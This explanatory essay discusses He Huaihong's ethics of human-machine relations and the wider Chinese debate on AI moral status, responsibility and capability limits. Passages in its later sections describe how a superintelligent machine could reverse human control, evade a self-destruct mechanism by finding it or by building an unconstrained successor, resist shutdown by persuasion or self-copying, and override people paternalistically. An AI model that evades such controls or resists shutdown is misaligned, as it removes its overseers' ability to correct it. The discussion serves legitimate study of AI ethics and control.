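# He Huaihong's essay on human relations with things, with people and with machines

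## The author, the essay and the debate it entered

He Huaihong's "人物、人际与人机关系——从伦理角度看人工智能" is an essay in moral philosophy about human relations with intelligent machines. The title translates roughly as "Relations with Things, with People and with Machines: Artificial Intelligence from an Ethical Point of View". In everyday Chinese, 人物 means a notable person or a figure in a story. Here 人 (person) and 物 (thing) keep their separate meanings, and together they refer to the relation between people and everything that is not a person. The essay reportedly appeared in the Shanghai journal *探索与争鸣* (*Exploration and Free Views*) around 2018, but the year, issue and page numbers are unconfirmed.

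He Huaihong, a professor at Peking University, compares human relations with machines to two older relations, those with things and with other people. The comparison raises the question of whether an intelligent machine is a thing, a person, or neither.

Whether a machine is a thing, a person or neither affects how people may treat it and who is to blame when it does harm. People own things, repair them and scrap them, and when a thing does damage they blame whoever made it badly or used it carelessly. Nobody may own a person, and people are responsible for what they do. If a self-driving car is a thing, the blame for an accident falls somewhere among the manufacturer, the owner and the people on the road. If it is a person, the blame might fall on the car alone, which would benefit the manufacturer, and scrapping the car would need a justification. If it is neither, both sets of rules fit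 badly and somebody has to work out a third.

By early 2018, Chinese scholars were asking who is responsible when robots cause harm. *人工智能与性别伦理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Gender Ethics") includes a review of their work. Lan Jiang asked who bears responsibility if a robot that is not a subject injures people in war. Wang Yong asked who pays when an intelligent robot injures someone or damages property. Some writers proposed an "electronic personhood" (电子人格) for robots, which would settle their rights and liabilities. Courts already treat companies as legal persons without supposing that they have minds, so a legislature could make a robot liable without changing its moral standing.

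### He Huaihong's earlier work

He took his doctorate at Renmin University and leads the ethics group in Peking University's philosophy department, according to a short profile from the University of British Columbia (UBC). He turned to technology late in his career. In the 1980s he worked mainly on Western philosophy and produced ten major translations, according to *Huaihong He*, the Berggruen Institute's profile of him as a 2019–2020 fellow of its China Center.

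The two translations that matter most here are of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which He translated with a collaborator, and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would occupy in it. Nozick argues that individuals have rights that limit what anyone, including the state, may do to them, even in pursuit of a good end. Although Rawls and Nozick disagree sharply about taxation and redistribution, both hold that nobody may sacrifice one person simply because others would gain more than that person loses.

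From the 1990s, He Huaihong wrote on ethical principles and Chinese history. The Berggruen Institute lists *良心论* (*A Theory of Conscience*) and two studies of Chinese society, *世袭社会* (*Hereditary Society*) and *选举社会* (*Selection Society*), in which he approaches social history through traditional ideas of justice. The Brookings Institution Press published his English-language book *Social Ethics in a Changing China: Moral Decay or Ethical Awakening?* in 2015. In it he seeks to rebuild a social ethics for a country that had grown rich quickly. According to the institute, he turned only in recent years to the ethics of high technology, along with civilization and desire, and war and peace.

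He Huaihong's ethics is often called "bottom-line ethics" (底线伦理), meaning a minimal morality that binds everyone. The abstract of He (2021), *在人性的范围内* ("Within the Limits of Human Nature"), contains a very similar idea, though not the term. In it, he suggests that people consider accepting a basic, universal moral norm to constrain their conduct, and he warns against a high-minded morality that demands more than human beings can bear.

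A minimal morality differs from a more ambitious one in what it makes compulsory. It forbids everyone to kill, for example, but treats giving away one's fortune as admirable but optional. It therefore has few rules, most of them prohibitions, and leaves people free to disagree about the good life.

This may have shaped what He asks of artificial intelligence, though the link is an inference from his general position. Someone who thinks this way will ask what nobody may do before asking what would be best, and will probably look for limits before virtues when considering machines. A rule that binds everyone also raises a difficulty, because it depends on some idea of who counts as "everyone", which philosophers could take for granted for most of history.

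### Agents, patients and superintelligence

Moral philosophers distinguish two roles that the ordinary word "person" combines. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible, such as an adult who lies under oath. A moral patient is a being to which others can owe something, whether or not it can owe anything in return. A newborn baby is a moral patient because its parents owe it care, though it owes nobody anything. Most adults are both agents and patients, while a stone is neither.

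Yang Tongjin (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The Continuing Expansion of the Scope of Moral Concern"), credits environmental ethics with drawing this distinction and using it to admit nonhuman beings as patients. Yang describes moral progress as a circle that widens from the family to the clan, to all of humanity, and then to animals, plants and nature as a whole. Robot ethicists have since extended the class of patients to manufactured robots and the class of agents to social robots with moral functions. Yang ends up with three types of agent and five types of patient.

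A weakness of the picture of a widening moral circle is that it makes robots look like the next in line. People included animals largely because animals can suffer. Anyone who wants to include robots needs either evidence that robots can suffer too or a different reason, and the history of earlier inclusions provides neither.

Dai Yibin offered a different reason in 2020. Hou Naizhen (2022) sets out the argument in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the Current State of AI Ethics Research in China"), a Japanese-language survey of the Chinese literature from July 2017 to January 2021. Dai holds that robots cannot be moral agents because they have no mental states, but that they might still become moral patients. Dai borrows from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom obligation begins in meeting the face of another person, and treats the robot as a "quasi-other" that depends on us. A robot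 gains this status only if it has learned language and actively turns toward people, as a care robot nursing an old man might, or if people have formed a meaningful relationship with it. What people owe the robot then depends on the relationship, regardless of what happens inside the machine.

Hou notes that Chinese authors translate "moral agent" sometimes as 道德行为者 (one who acts morally) and sometimes as 道德主体 (moral subject). A Chinese dispute about whether a machine is a "subject" (主体) may therefore be about responsibility, consciousness, or both.

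Superintelligence is machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence in nearly every respect. It would outdo the best chemists, generals and novelists, so a program that surpasses humans only at Go does not qualify. Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), uses the idea in this sense and warns that such an intelligence might dominate, enslave or even exterminate humanity. Han, who teaches in the same department as He Huaihong, is nonetheless an optimist. He thinks people increase their own intellectual powers as they build and improve these machines, and he criticizes the popular tendency to deny that human nature must change while despairing of what AI will do.

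In an April 2018 paper that Hou also summarizes, Zhao Tingyang thought that a machine would become something like a god if it could both invent languages and reflect on its own system as a whole, and that humans would then lose their place in the world. His more immediate worries were self-driving cars, unemployment, autonomous weapons, and a life in which people no longer need one another.

Chen Xiaoping, who chaired the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, took the distant danger less seriously. He said in December 2019 that the prediction of machines ruling humanity had not come from AI experts and that nothing showed it was bound to happen. He considered machine rule impossible in the short term and a matter for scientific study in the long term. His claim about the experts was wrong, or at least too sweeping, because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist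 at Berkeley, had already warned that the improper use of machines could threaten human survival. Chinese writers were citing this warning in 2016.

### The debate in 2017 and 2018

One essay that cited Russell was *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World"), published in June 2016 on 人民论坛网, the website of the magazine *People's Tribune*. Three months earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten a former world champion at Go. The essay classes AlphaGo as a thing. It argues that the program "learns" only in a metaphorical sense, and that its learning remains the ability of a tool. According to the essay, such a machine might well pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for human in conversation, and still have no thoughts about anything and no felt experience. If it ever slipped out of control, the essay says, it would do so in the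 same way as familiar technologies such as aircraft, dams and nuclear power.

By the summer of 2017 the subject had reached the newspapers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke in Beijing on 6 July. An engineer told a panel convened by the Shanghai daily *Wenhui Bao* that Harari had predicted that inorganic beings would gradually bring the organic human species to an end. *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报, 2017) printed the reply of one panelist, Yu Hai, on 19 July. Yu agreed with Harari that every machine so far has intelligence without consciousness, but argued that the prediction that machines will replace humans assumes they are conscious and fails without that assumption. Yu added that a machine may learn what people like but, having neither heart nor lungs, will never understand why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

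Yu's first point accurately states what many people in the debate believed, but the second does not follow from it. A virus can wipe out a population without being conscious, and a machine that pursued some goal efficiently enough could displace people without understanding *Hamlet*. Whether machines are subjects is a separate question from whether they are dangerous, and much of the Chinese discussion in these years conflated the two.

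The same month, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划), which uses the word "ethics" about fifteen times, by Hou's count. The plan treated ethics as a support for building the technology, listing laws, regulations and ethical norms among the "safeguard measures" (保障措施) for the Council's AI strategy. The China Electronics Standardization Institute later explained that the government was concerned about AI's effects on society and also wanted an ethical system that would keep development safe, reliable and controllable. Further documents followed, including eight governance principles that a national expert committee issued in June 2019, covering matters such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility.

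Norms of this sort set out how developers and companies should behave, and people can write them without deciding what a machine is. From the second half of 2017, philosophers published a growing number of papers on that question.

Duan Weiwen's paper of that year is a good example of the cautious answer. Duan argued that today's AI can look like a subject, but only through functional imitation, because its designers have made it behave as a person would. Duan called such a machine a quasi-subject, since it has no will, self-awareness or freedom of choice.

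Duan also objected to picturing humans on one side and AI on the other. He proposed instead a model with several parties: whoever controls the system, the AI together with its designer, and the ordinary user. Suppose a care robot drops a patient. The hospital controls the robot, a company designed it, and the patient is the user. Duan wants investigators to separate responsibility for control from responsibility for design, so they would ask both whether the hospital ran the robot badly and whether the company built it badly. Neither would be excused because the robot acts like a nurse. Duan adds that designers have obligations not only to their users but to society as a whole and even to humanity.

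This is a sensible way of assigning blame, whether or not one accepts Duan's view of what machines lack. That view is open to challenge on the point of "functional imitation". Cheng Guangyun (2019), in *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations*, agreed that AI so far simulates the function of human thinking and not its structure. But Cheng also argued that distinguishing a machine that is a tool from a robot that is a subject requires defining the human by function rather than by essence. On that definition, being "merely functional" no longer counts against a machine. Wu Tongli (2020) went further, arguing that an AI that can judge a situation independently and adjust its rules to fit has real autonomy, and that people should recognize it as a moral subject.

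The disagreement is about whether a subject must have a will or an awareness behind its behavior. Better machines will not settle it, because someone on Duan's side can describe any improvement as better imitation, while someone on Wu's side can describe it as more autonomy.

Confucian scholars approached the problem through the classical distinction between humans and beasts (人禽之辨). In the winter of 2018 the academy Kongxuetang held a debate on whether it applies to robots. Dai Maotang and Zuo Hui argued, much as Duan did, that a robot has no self-awareness and therefore no free will, so it cannot have morality, which depends on a will that governs itself. Wu Genyou and Dong Ping focused more on the purpose of distinguishing humans from machines. For Wu it is to keep technology from alienating people and deepening inequality, and for Dong it is to uphold human dignity. Unlike Dai and Zuo's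 argument, these reasons for the distinction would still hold if a robot became conscious.

Xie, Chen and Yang (2019), reviewing the field in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突?* ("How to Understand the Ethical Conflicts of Artificial Intelligence?"), sort attitudes toward AI into traditional, cautious and optimistic camps and trace the ethical conflict over human-machine relations to the differences among them. The dispute has continued, and Tian Haiping (2025), in *人与类人之间的道德前景* ("The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents"), still holds that AI lacks subjecthood and cannot ultimately leave behind its original form as a tool. Luo Ao and Li Tao, in *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能* ("The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms"), describe AI as having moved from instrument to collaborator and then to quasi-subject. They use "quasi-subject" to mark a rise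 in AI's status, whereas Duan had used it to limit how far that status could rise.

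## Three relations: with things, with people, with machines

Duan and Wu disagree about what a machine is. He Huaihong's title starts from how people relate to it, which is a different question, because people can treat the same thing in very different ways. One family may keep a rabbit as a pet, while another may eat it. How He defines the three relations, and which examples he uses, is unconfirmed. His views can only be reconstructed from his title, the usual meaning of the words and his later writing.

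### Things and people

The human-thing relation (人物关系) is between people and everything that is not a person, including rivers and cattle as well as tools and houses. Mostly people act on things, and their control has largely grown over time, from the sharpened stone to the hydroelectric dam. In his 2021 essay on human nature, He calls this control 控物能力, the ability to control things, and compares it with 自控能力, the ability to control oneself. Poor self-control does more damage when people have more powerful tools, and He thinks that power over things has far outgrown self-control. He also thinks the great dangers people now face may come from people themselves.

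Many philosophers think that people owe something to things, or at least to living things, though the simplest view is that people owe things nothing and that someone who burns down a neighbor's barn wrongs only the neighbor. Paul Taylor, an American environmental philosopher on whom Yang Tongjin relies, holds that people have four duties to nature: to do it no harm, to leave it alone, to keep faith with it and to make up for the wrongs they do it. An old Chinese doctrine goes further and treats humankind and all other things as one body (万物一体). Hou traces it to the *Zhuangzi* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*, and describes how the Confucian Wang Yangming extended the compassion people feel for their kin to birds, grass, trees and even stones. So a Chinese philosopher can call a machine a thing and still think that people owe it something.

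The interpersonal relation (人际关系) is the relation between people, in which each side can make claims on the other. A lender can demand his money back, the borrower can plead for more time, and either can accuse the other of cheating. Yang Tongjin, again following Taylor, says a moral agent must be able to tell right from wrong, weigh reasons, decide based on them, find the will to carry out the decision, and answer to others for failing to. He Huaihong holds a minimal morality, so he presumably thinks the core of what people owe one another is a short list of prohibitions that protects everyone, including those who cannot reciprocate.

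People want good will from one another as well as good behavior. The English philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that if someone steps on my hand, the pain may be the same whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but I resent it only if they did it out of contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the attitude behind an act. Ho Tsung-Hsing (2020), a philosopher in Taiwan, builds on Strawson to argue in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義* ("Rethinking Moral Anthropomorphism about Robots") that robots are not persons and therefore cannot take part in interpersonal relations.

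People have drawn the line between persons and things very badly in the past. Yang Tongjin retells an example from the American conservationist Aldo Leopold. Odysseus, home from the war, hanged twelve slave women, and nobody condemned him, because the women were property. Later generations came to regard slaves as persons, not because slaves had changed but because their owners had been wrong all along. A machine could likewise already be owed something that people fail to see. It could also be a thing now and become something else later, or stay a thing forever.

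### Where a machine belongs

He Huaihong's title lists machines separately from things and people, which suggests he thought the human-machine relation (人机关系) raised problems that the two older relations did not cover. It does not show that he considered machines a third kind of being. Someone could hold that machines are things and still discuss them separately, just as a shepherd owns both his dog and his crook but has a different relation with each. Which view He Huaihong takes is unconfirmed.

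Other writers have defended every possible view, but there is no sign that any of them was responding to He. Yang Tongjin does not cite him, and Hou's survey of the field does not mention him. The American philosopher David Gunkel posed nearly the same question in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023). Shimizu's Japanese review, "Is a Robot a Person, a Thing, or Something Else?" (2025), places that book in a "relational turn", in which a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it.

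Li Jianhua takes the strictest view in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* (2024). Li accepts that a robot may "participate" in ethical life through its preset programs, but denies that this makes it an ethical subject, since it has no self-awareness and cannot explain its actions. Li therefore holds that humans bear full rather than shared responsibility for AI, and that robot ethics is the ethics of the people who design, develop, apply and operate robots.

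This has the practical advantage that a manufacturer cannot shift part of the blame onto its product. But one of Li's two reasons was already shaky in 2024. Chatbots will explain their actions to anyone who asks, and though their explanations may often be false, so are many that people give for their own actions. Li's argument would be stronger if it relied on self-awareness alone. Even then, it would address only who is to blame, not whether a robot is a moral patient.

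Tian Haiping also classes machines as things, but describes AI agents as "ethical things" (伦理物), which have a place in social and moral life that a spade does not.

Chen Xiaoping, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, thinks a third kind of entity may be emerging, one that is "nonhuman and non-thing" (非人，非物). He bases this on an experiment with Jiajia (佳佳), an interactive robot developed by his university. According to Hou, Chen reported in 2020 that participants clearly felt Jiajia was neither a person nor a thing.

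The finding is interesting, but it is about the participants. A face and a voice may be enough to make people feel that something is not a mere thing, and many people would be reluctant to stick a pin in a doll's eye. Chen gives a further reason for caution in a paper from September of the same year, where he observes that people usually do not care whether the emotion a robot displays is real, and do not carefully distinguish it from human emotion. He adds that experts could hardly endorse this habit, and asks whether society should accept the people who have it or correct them. If the habit needs correcting, what people felt about Jiajia is weak evidence about what Jiajia is.

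Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University, bases his argument on what machines now do. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Inquiry"), Yang (2025) disputes the idea that AI develops smoothly from narrow to general to superintelligent systems and remains an ever-better tool throughout. He compares its development to a rock that has cracked without splitting apart. The technical crack is the step from tool to agent (智能体). Others open when a superintelligent agent becomes a subject of knowledge and when AI raises questions about human existence. Yang concludes that AI is a new agent and a new "other". He had already told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that people should stop seeing humanoid robots purely as tools and see them as a "potential other", and that society needs basic principles on how far such robots may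 interact with people and how much room they have for rights.

The step from tool to agent is real and important. A hammer does nothing until someone swings it, while a software agent given a goal works out its own steps, including some its user never thought of. But 智能体 is an engineer's word for a system that pursues goals, and a system can do that without being able to act rightly or wrongly. Someone can accept everything Yang says about the technical break and still give the machine the same rank as before. Zhu Konglin did so in an interview with People's Daily (2026) about that year's World AI Conference, which had put living with thinking machines first among its four questions about AI. Zhu said AI is developing from a tool that follows instructions into a machine that makes decisions, but insisted that it must always serve people.

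Liu Yongan argues, in a 2021 paper that Hou summarizes, that a machine would need felt experience to be more than a thing. According to Liu, AI has no biological body to produce such experience, and behavior that looks like the expression of a mind is merely functional, since people can observe it only from the outside. Peng Guoxiang accepts the same test but is more hopeful about the result. He thinks people should treat an AI with consciousness and emotions as a humanlike creature, which might turn out to be a friend. Cheng would instead change the definition of the human, and Dai Yibin would judge a machine's status by its relationship with people.

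A well-known difficulty for Liu's argument is that people also observe one another only from the outside. Yang Tongjin uses this point to defend robots. He argues that nobody has direct access to anyone else's motives, so in practice people judge one another by conduct, and they should judge robots the same way. Liu could reply that people have more than conduct to go on when judging one another, because they share the same kind of body and brain, which a robot lacks. How much this similarity matters depends on whether experience needs a biological body, and Liu and his opponents disagree about that.

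### A care robot and an old man

Suppose an old man lives alone with a care robot, and his son and daughter have stopped visiting. This case involves all three relations at once, though the example is not He's.

If the robot is a thing, the son who bought it should keep it safe and in repair, and he may replace it with a newer model whenever he likes. If the old man kicks it, he only damages his son's property. Yang Tongjin would say that the kick also matters morally. He sets out four arguments that robot ethicists give for treating robots as moral patients, and two of them concern its effect on the old man himself. Aquinas and Kant both held that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to people, and the same could be true of people who are cruel to robots. Kant also held that a man who kills his dog because it is too old to serve him damages his own humanity. On the same reasoning,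 someone who abuses the machine that looks after him makes himself a worse person.

Neither argument requires the robot to feel anything, so someone who thinks it is a thing can accept both. Evidence could settle the claim that cruelty spreads, but Yang supports it only by comparison with a common worry about violent video games.

His other two arguments do give the robot a standing of its own. Yang supports the first, the argument from conduct, by pointing out that people judge companies by what they do, though a company has no nervous system and cannot suffer. But people hold companies responsible without supposing that anyone can be cruel to them, so the comparison helps to show that a robot could be an agent but does little to show that it is a patient. Yang's other argument is that if people use sex robots without asking for consent, they will come to accept a culture of rape, so they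 must treat these robots as members of a shared moral community. He then says that nobody could deny care robots the same standing. But the danger he describes is to human beings, and a machine programmed to agree is not really consenting. Yang also has in mind a much more advanced robot than the old man's probably is, one that closely resembles an adult human in appearance, behavior and reasoning, like Ava in the film *Ex Machina*.

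The son and daughter owe their father something as his children. If that includes some of their company, neither the robot nor a hired nurse can provide it, even if the son can truthfully say that his father is clean, fed and never alone. The nurse would at least be another person in the house, who might grow fond of the old man or tired of him. Fu Changzhen, drawing on the Confucian idea of compassion, argues that a robot's emotions are probably only reactions to situations and not natural feelings.

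Suppose the old man wants a second glass of baijiu, a strong liquor, against his doctor's orders. If his daughter hides the bottle, he can be furious with her and she can argue or apologize, because they have a relationship in which the quarrel makes sense. If the robot hides it, he may still be furious, but on Ho's account there is nobody for him to resent or forgive. Ho uses paternalism, overriding people's wishes for their own good, as his test case. He concludes that robots should face stricter limits on paternalism than humans do, and he rejects the principle that whatever moral rules apply to humans apply equally to robots.

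Ho's rule would be pointless if applied to a spade and too strict if applied to a daughter. This is the best reason so far for giving the human-machine relation its own rules, and it holds whether or not the robot has any claims.

The same holds when the son wants to replace the robot. If the old man has talked to it every evening for three years, he may grieve for it, so the family should ask him before they send it away, though they needn't ask the robot. Dai would go further and say the attachment has made the robot itself a moral patient. Chen's question about correcting people also looks harder here, because taking away the old man's illusion, if he has one, would leave him with no company.

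### What happens among people

Zhu told People's Daily that old people already use AI for conversation and company. Zhao Tingyang worries that people will stop needing one another, which ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China* describes as alienation between people. His worry applies to the old man, whose robot has made it easier for his children to stay away. They might have felt obliged to visit when he had nobody to cook for him, but now they can check on him through an app.

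*The Discursive Paradox of AI Criticism* uses this kind of change to object to all talk of a "human-machine relationship". It argues that such talk treats people and machines as two parties that shape each other, and so neglects how new technology changes relations between people. The paper asks why a killing by a robot should cause more panic than a murder by a human, and warns that this simplified view may mislead lawmakers. For example, regulators could approve the old man's robot after testing its safety, privacy and manners, without anyone asking when his daughter last visited.

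The objection is a good one, but the human-machine relation still has a use. Better relations within the family would not settle whether a robot may hide the bottle, which is a question about what a machine may do to a person.

He Huaihong partly meets the objection by treating relations among people as a separate category, which keeps them in view when the subject is machines. But the robot affects the old man's family through his relation with it, and someone who examines each relation separately could miss that. It is unconfirmed whether He's essay traces such effects from one relation to another. In 2021 he warned that power over things has outgrown self-control, which suggests that he would look for the trouble in the son and daughter before the robot.

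## The case for limiting what machines can do

If people's power over things has outgrown their self-control, they can either learn to control themselves better or give up some of that power. He's 2021 essay suggests both. He asks whether humans can keep perfecting themselves without limit, and he calls endless progress in a single direction a modern "myth" that drives new technology beyond human control. He would like people to care less about mastering things and satisfying material desires, and more about the life of the spirit.

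Anyone who believes this has a reason to hold some technologies back, and AI is an obvious candidate. It is unconfirmed whether He's essay draws that conclusion, or which abilities, if any, he would withhold from machines. Still, the three relations could be used to argue for a capability limit, a restriction on what a machine is able or permitted to do.

### Who controls whom

The argument starts from the human-thing relation, in which people control things, including animals far stronger than themselves, mainly because people are more intelligent. A machine more intelligent than people could therefore reverse the relation and control them. Its makers might try to prevent this by giving it good values, but they cannot rely on that working. So people should limit what machines can do, and start early, while people are still more intelligent than machines.

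The claim about intelligence is roughly right. A tiger could kill any zookeeper, but people keep tigers in cages. People also owe their position to their hands, language and numbers, and they have never brought influenza under control, though a virus has no intelligence. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a large enough advantage in intelligence can bring control, which the tiger example supports.

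The reversal is more disputed. Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argues that the danger will come from a machine's self-consciousness rather than its capacity. He thinks a machine becomes a challenge to humanity once it can reflect on its own system and work out how to remake it with new rules. Such reflection is itself a capability, so Zhao's argument gives a reason to limit it in particular, even though the argument seems to count against limiting capabilities in general, because a very able machine without self-consciousness would be no great threat on his view.

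Li Jianhua is more reassuring, holding that human relations and ethical order are "exclusive" to mankind, so even a super AI will not subvert them. That may be true and still offer little protection. A super AI could have power over people without belonging to their ethical order, just as people decide which cattle go to slaughter without having a place in the herd's social life.

Du Yanyong proposed capability limits in 2016 without relying on the reversal. According to Hou, Du argued that AI development brings unforeseeable risks even if AI never surpasses humans, as Stephen Hawking feared it would. This is a more modest basis for a limit, and probably a stronger one, because it applies to machines that already exist.

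### Whether good values would be enough

Value instilling means trying to make a machine safe by giving it moral rules or human values. If it worked reliably, there would be much less reason to limit what machines can do.

Wang Tianen argued in 2020 that giving machines human values is difficult in both theory and practice. In Hou's summary, Wang points out that people already struggle to decide which values they themselves should hold, and that choosing values for a machine is harder still. In the case of the old man with the care robot, for example, the son might want the robot to put his father's health first, while the father might want it to leave him alone. Both wishes reflect recognizably human values.

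Wang proposes using a future superintelligence to help solve such problems. This looks circular, because people would need to trust the machine's values before they could take its advice about values. Wang also thinks that traditional ethics, as it stands, cannot deal with a threat to human existence. He says that people who build a world of artificial beings are playing the part of God and should consider the consequences as a creator would.

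Engineers have mostly tried to represent human values explicitly or to shape a machine's behavior from outside. Xia Yonghong (2025) argues that both methods face the problem of common sense, the everyday knowledge people use to judge what matters in a situation. A machine that learned through a body of its own might acquire that knowledge, but it would also generate its own values, which might be hostile. Xia instead proposes a "symbiosis" of values, in which humans and machines benefit from each other's survival and recognize each other's values.

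Some of this difficulty has eased. Chatbots trained on enormous amounts of text have acquired a good deal of common sense, and they can discuss the old man's drinking as sensibly as many people. But it is still hard to get a machine to act on the values it can describe, in situations its makers did not foresee.

A test can only partly show whether a machine will do this. The machine may do well because its makers trained it on similar cases, and anyone who looks only at the score will then think it safer than it is. The case for limits requires only that nobody can rely on instilling values in machines, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it never works.

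The difficulty may grow as machines improve. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) notes that "superalignment", the attempt to align a superintelligence with human values, requires the weaker party to prevail over the stronger. Yang proposes that a superintelligence should treat human beings as ends. When people order it to shut down, it should do so without talking them out of it or copying itself elsewhere. This describes how a safe machine would behave but does not explain how to make a machine behave that way, and a machine that accepted the principle would already have the values its makers wanted.

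In March 2025 Yang had told Xinmin Weekly that the basic ethical settings of humanoid robots should include some rigid value alignment, but that people should not restrict the robots' ability to evolve and should leave them some room to learn without supervision. This combination is risky if values instilled at the start may fail in situations the makers did not foresee, because a robot that keeps evolving will keep meeting such situations.

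### Du's limits and Zhao's self-destruct program

Du proposed combining values with limits by designing ethics into AI products and restricting both the range of uses for AI and how intelligent it may become.

A restriction on uses is fairly easy to enforce. A government that forbids AI to decide on prison sentences can check whether courts comply. A restriction on intelligence is harder to enforce, because someone has to measure intelligence, and machines have very uneven abilities. AlphaGo could beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. A single ceiling low enough to stop a machine that is dangerous in one respect would also block a machine that is useful in another.

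Zhao Tingyang would limit a single act, self-modification, because he fears a machine that can rewrite its own rules. In his 2018 essay, as ChinAI summarizes it, he proposes a kind of bomb inside the AI that destroys the system if it tries to modify its own programming. He kept the idea in a 2022 book. According to Zhou's review of that book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao thinks present AI lacks subjectivity, and he wants self-destruct mechanisms for a future kind that has it.

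The bomb could fail, because a machine clever enough to rewrite itself may be clever enough to find the bomb first. A machine could also avoid the bomb without touching its own program, by helping engineers write a successor that has none. Yang mentions a thought experiment called the "Gödel bomb", which its proposer has since abandoned, but it is unconfirmed whether this was Zhao's device.

Besides the bomb, Zhao wants practically boundless energy, so that people and superintelligent machines have no need to compete for it, and a new world political order that he calls *Tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"). Zhou explains that such an order would use global authority to restrict high-risk behavior anywhere. It is a remote prospect, but Zhao recognizes that a country that limits its own machines gets little protection if its neighbors build unlimited ones, a problem that a purely technical proposal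 leaves out.

### Three Chinese objections

Fang Xudong objected in 2020 that a machine under such tight control would no longer be AI. He was criticizing the philosopher JeeLoo Liu, who had drawn up rules for robots from three virtues in the *Analects*. Liu's robot must first of all fulfill its assigned role (忠, loyalty). Where it has other options, it must not do to people what they would least want (恕, reciprocity). Within those rules, it must help people improve morally and refuse to help them do evil (仁, humanity).

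Hou describes how Liu tests these rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot driving the trolley should divert it, because that is part of its job. Any other robot should do nothing, and no robot should push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Liu thinks people would rather a robot did not act when both acting and not acting would cause harm.

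Liu's rules are values, but the first works much like a capability limit because it keeps each robot within its role. Fang argues that people could stop an AI from acting on its own view of what is best only by keeping its intelligence very low, which would leave them with a mere machine.

A machine can be very intelligent and still have permission to do very little, just as a brilliant accountant may have no authority to sign checks. Even if a limited machine did not deserve the name "AI", that would be no reason to remove the limit.

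Fang's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a robot that puts its role first may be morally indifferent. Mencius, the Confucian philosopher, said that anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and would try to help. A robot gardener that kept to its role would ignore the child and go on trimming the hedge. Its makers could add an exception for emergencies, but the robot would then have to judge what counts as an emergency, so the limit would depend on its judgment. They could at least require it to call for help, which takes less judgment, but help may come too late.

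Chen Xiaoping objected in December 2019 that new industries have always had problems at first, and that only further development of the technology and the industry removes them. In his view, slowing an industry down because it has problems only delays the solutions.

Many problems can be solved by learning from mistakes, as long as people can still correct them afterward. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, which they could not have done if nobody had flown. If a machine took control away from people, they would no longer be able to correct the mistake. Hou makes clear that Chen was talking about the misuse of immature technology, with data privacy and fairness among his examples, and that he treated loss of control as a separate matter.

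A limit can be narrower than a slowdown of the whole industry. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) reports on an open letter, supported by some AI pioneers, that called for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. In an interview there, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explains why safety should be the top priority. A company could obey such a prohibition and still improve its medical software. Chen's point applies more strongly to Du's ceiling on intelligence, which could keep people from building tools that find and fix faults in other machines.

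Peng Guoxiang objected to the fear of AI in 2020, drawing on the doctrine that all things form one body. He argued that the fear rests on a human-centered assumption that AI is only a tool for people to control. Those who assume this will see any conscious AI as a danger and rule out living with it before they have tried. Bing Song writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that aspects of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help to explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts, though many of them worry deeply about the loss of human autonomy.

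Peng has found a real weakness in the argument from control, which moves from "people rule things" to "machines might rule people" as if ruling and submitting were the only possibilities. People who live together as friends or fellow citizens do neither. He Huaihong might well have some sympathy with this objection, since in 2021 he wanted people to care less about controlling things.

Someone can fear a powerful machine without thinking that human beings are the center of the world, just as a rabbit can run from a fox without believing that rabbits are important. People also limit the powers of those they regard as equals. For example, they give a president a fixed term without treating the president as a tool.

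Peng's view does affect which limit to choose. Zhao's bomb would go off when a machine began to remake itself, which Zhao considers a mark of self-consciousness. If Peng is right that people might owe friendship to a conscious machine, the bomb would kill the machine just as it became a being that could be wronged, whereas refusing to build it would wrong nobody.

### A limit that does not depend on danger

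All these arguments treat a limit as a precaution that people could drop if they found a way to make machines safe. Ho Tsung-Hsing gives a reason for a limit that would remain even then. He is willing to call a robot a moral agent, in a thin sense, if its conduct meets human moral standards, for example if it does not shove people aside or leave without paying when sent to the supermarket. He still wants tighter limits on its paternalism than on a person's.

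He Huaihong's argument begins with a boy who has bad teeth and refuses to sit in the dentist's chair. The boy's father may hold him down because of his relation to his son. A classmate's mother who happens to be there would need the father's consent, even though the treatment would do the boy just as much good and be just as much against his wishes.

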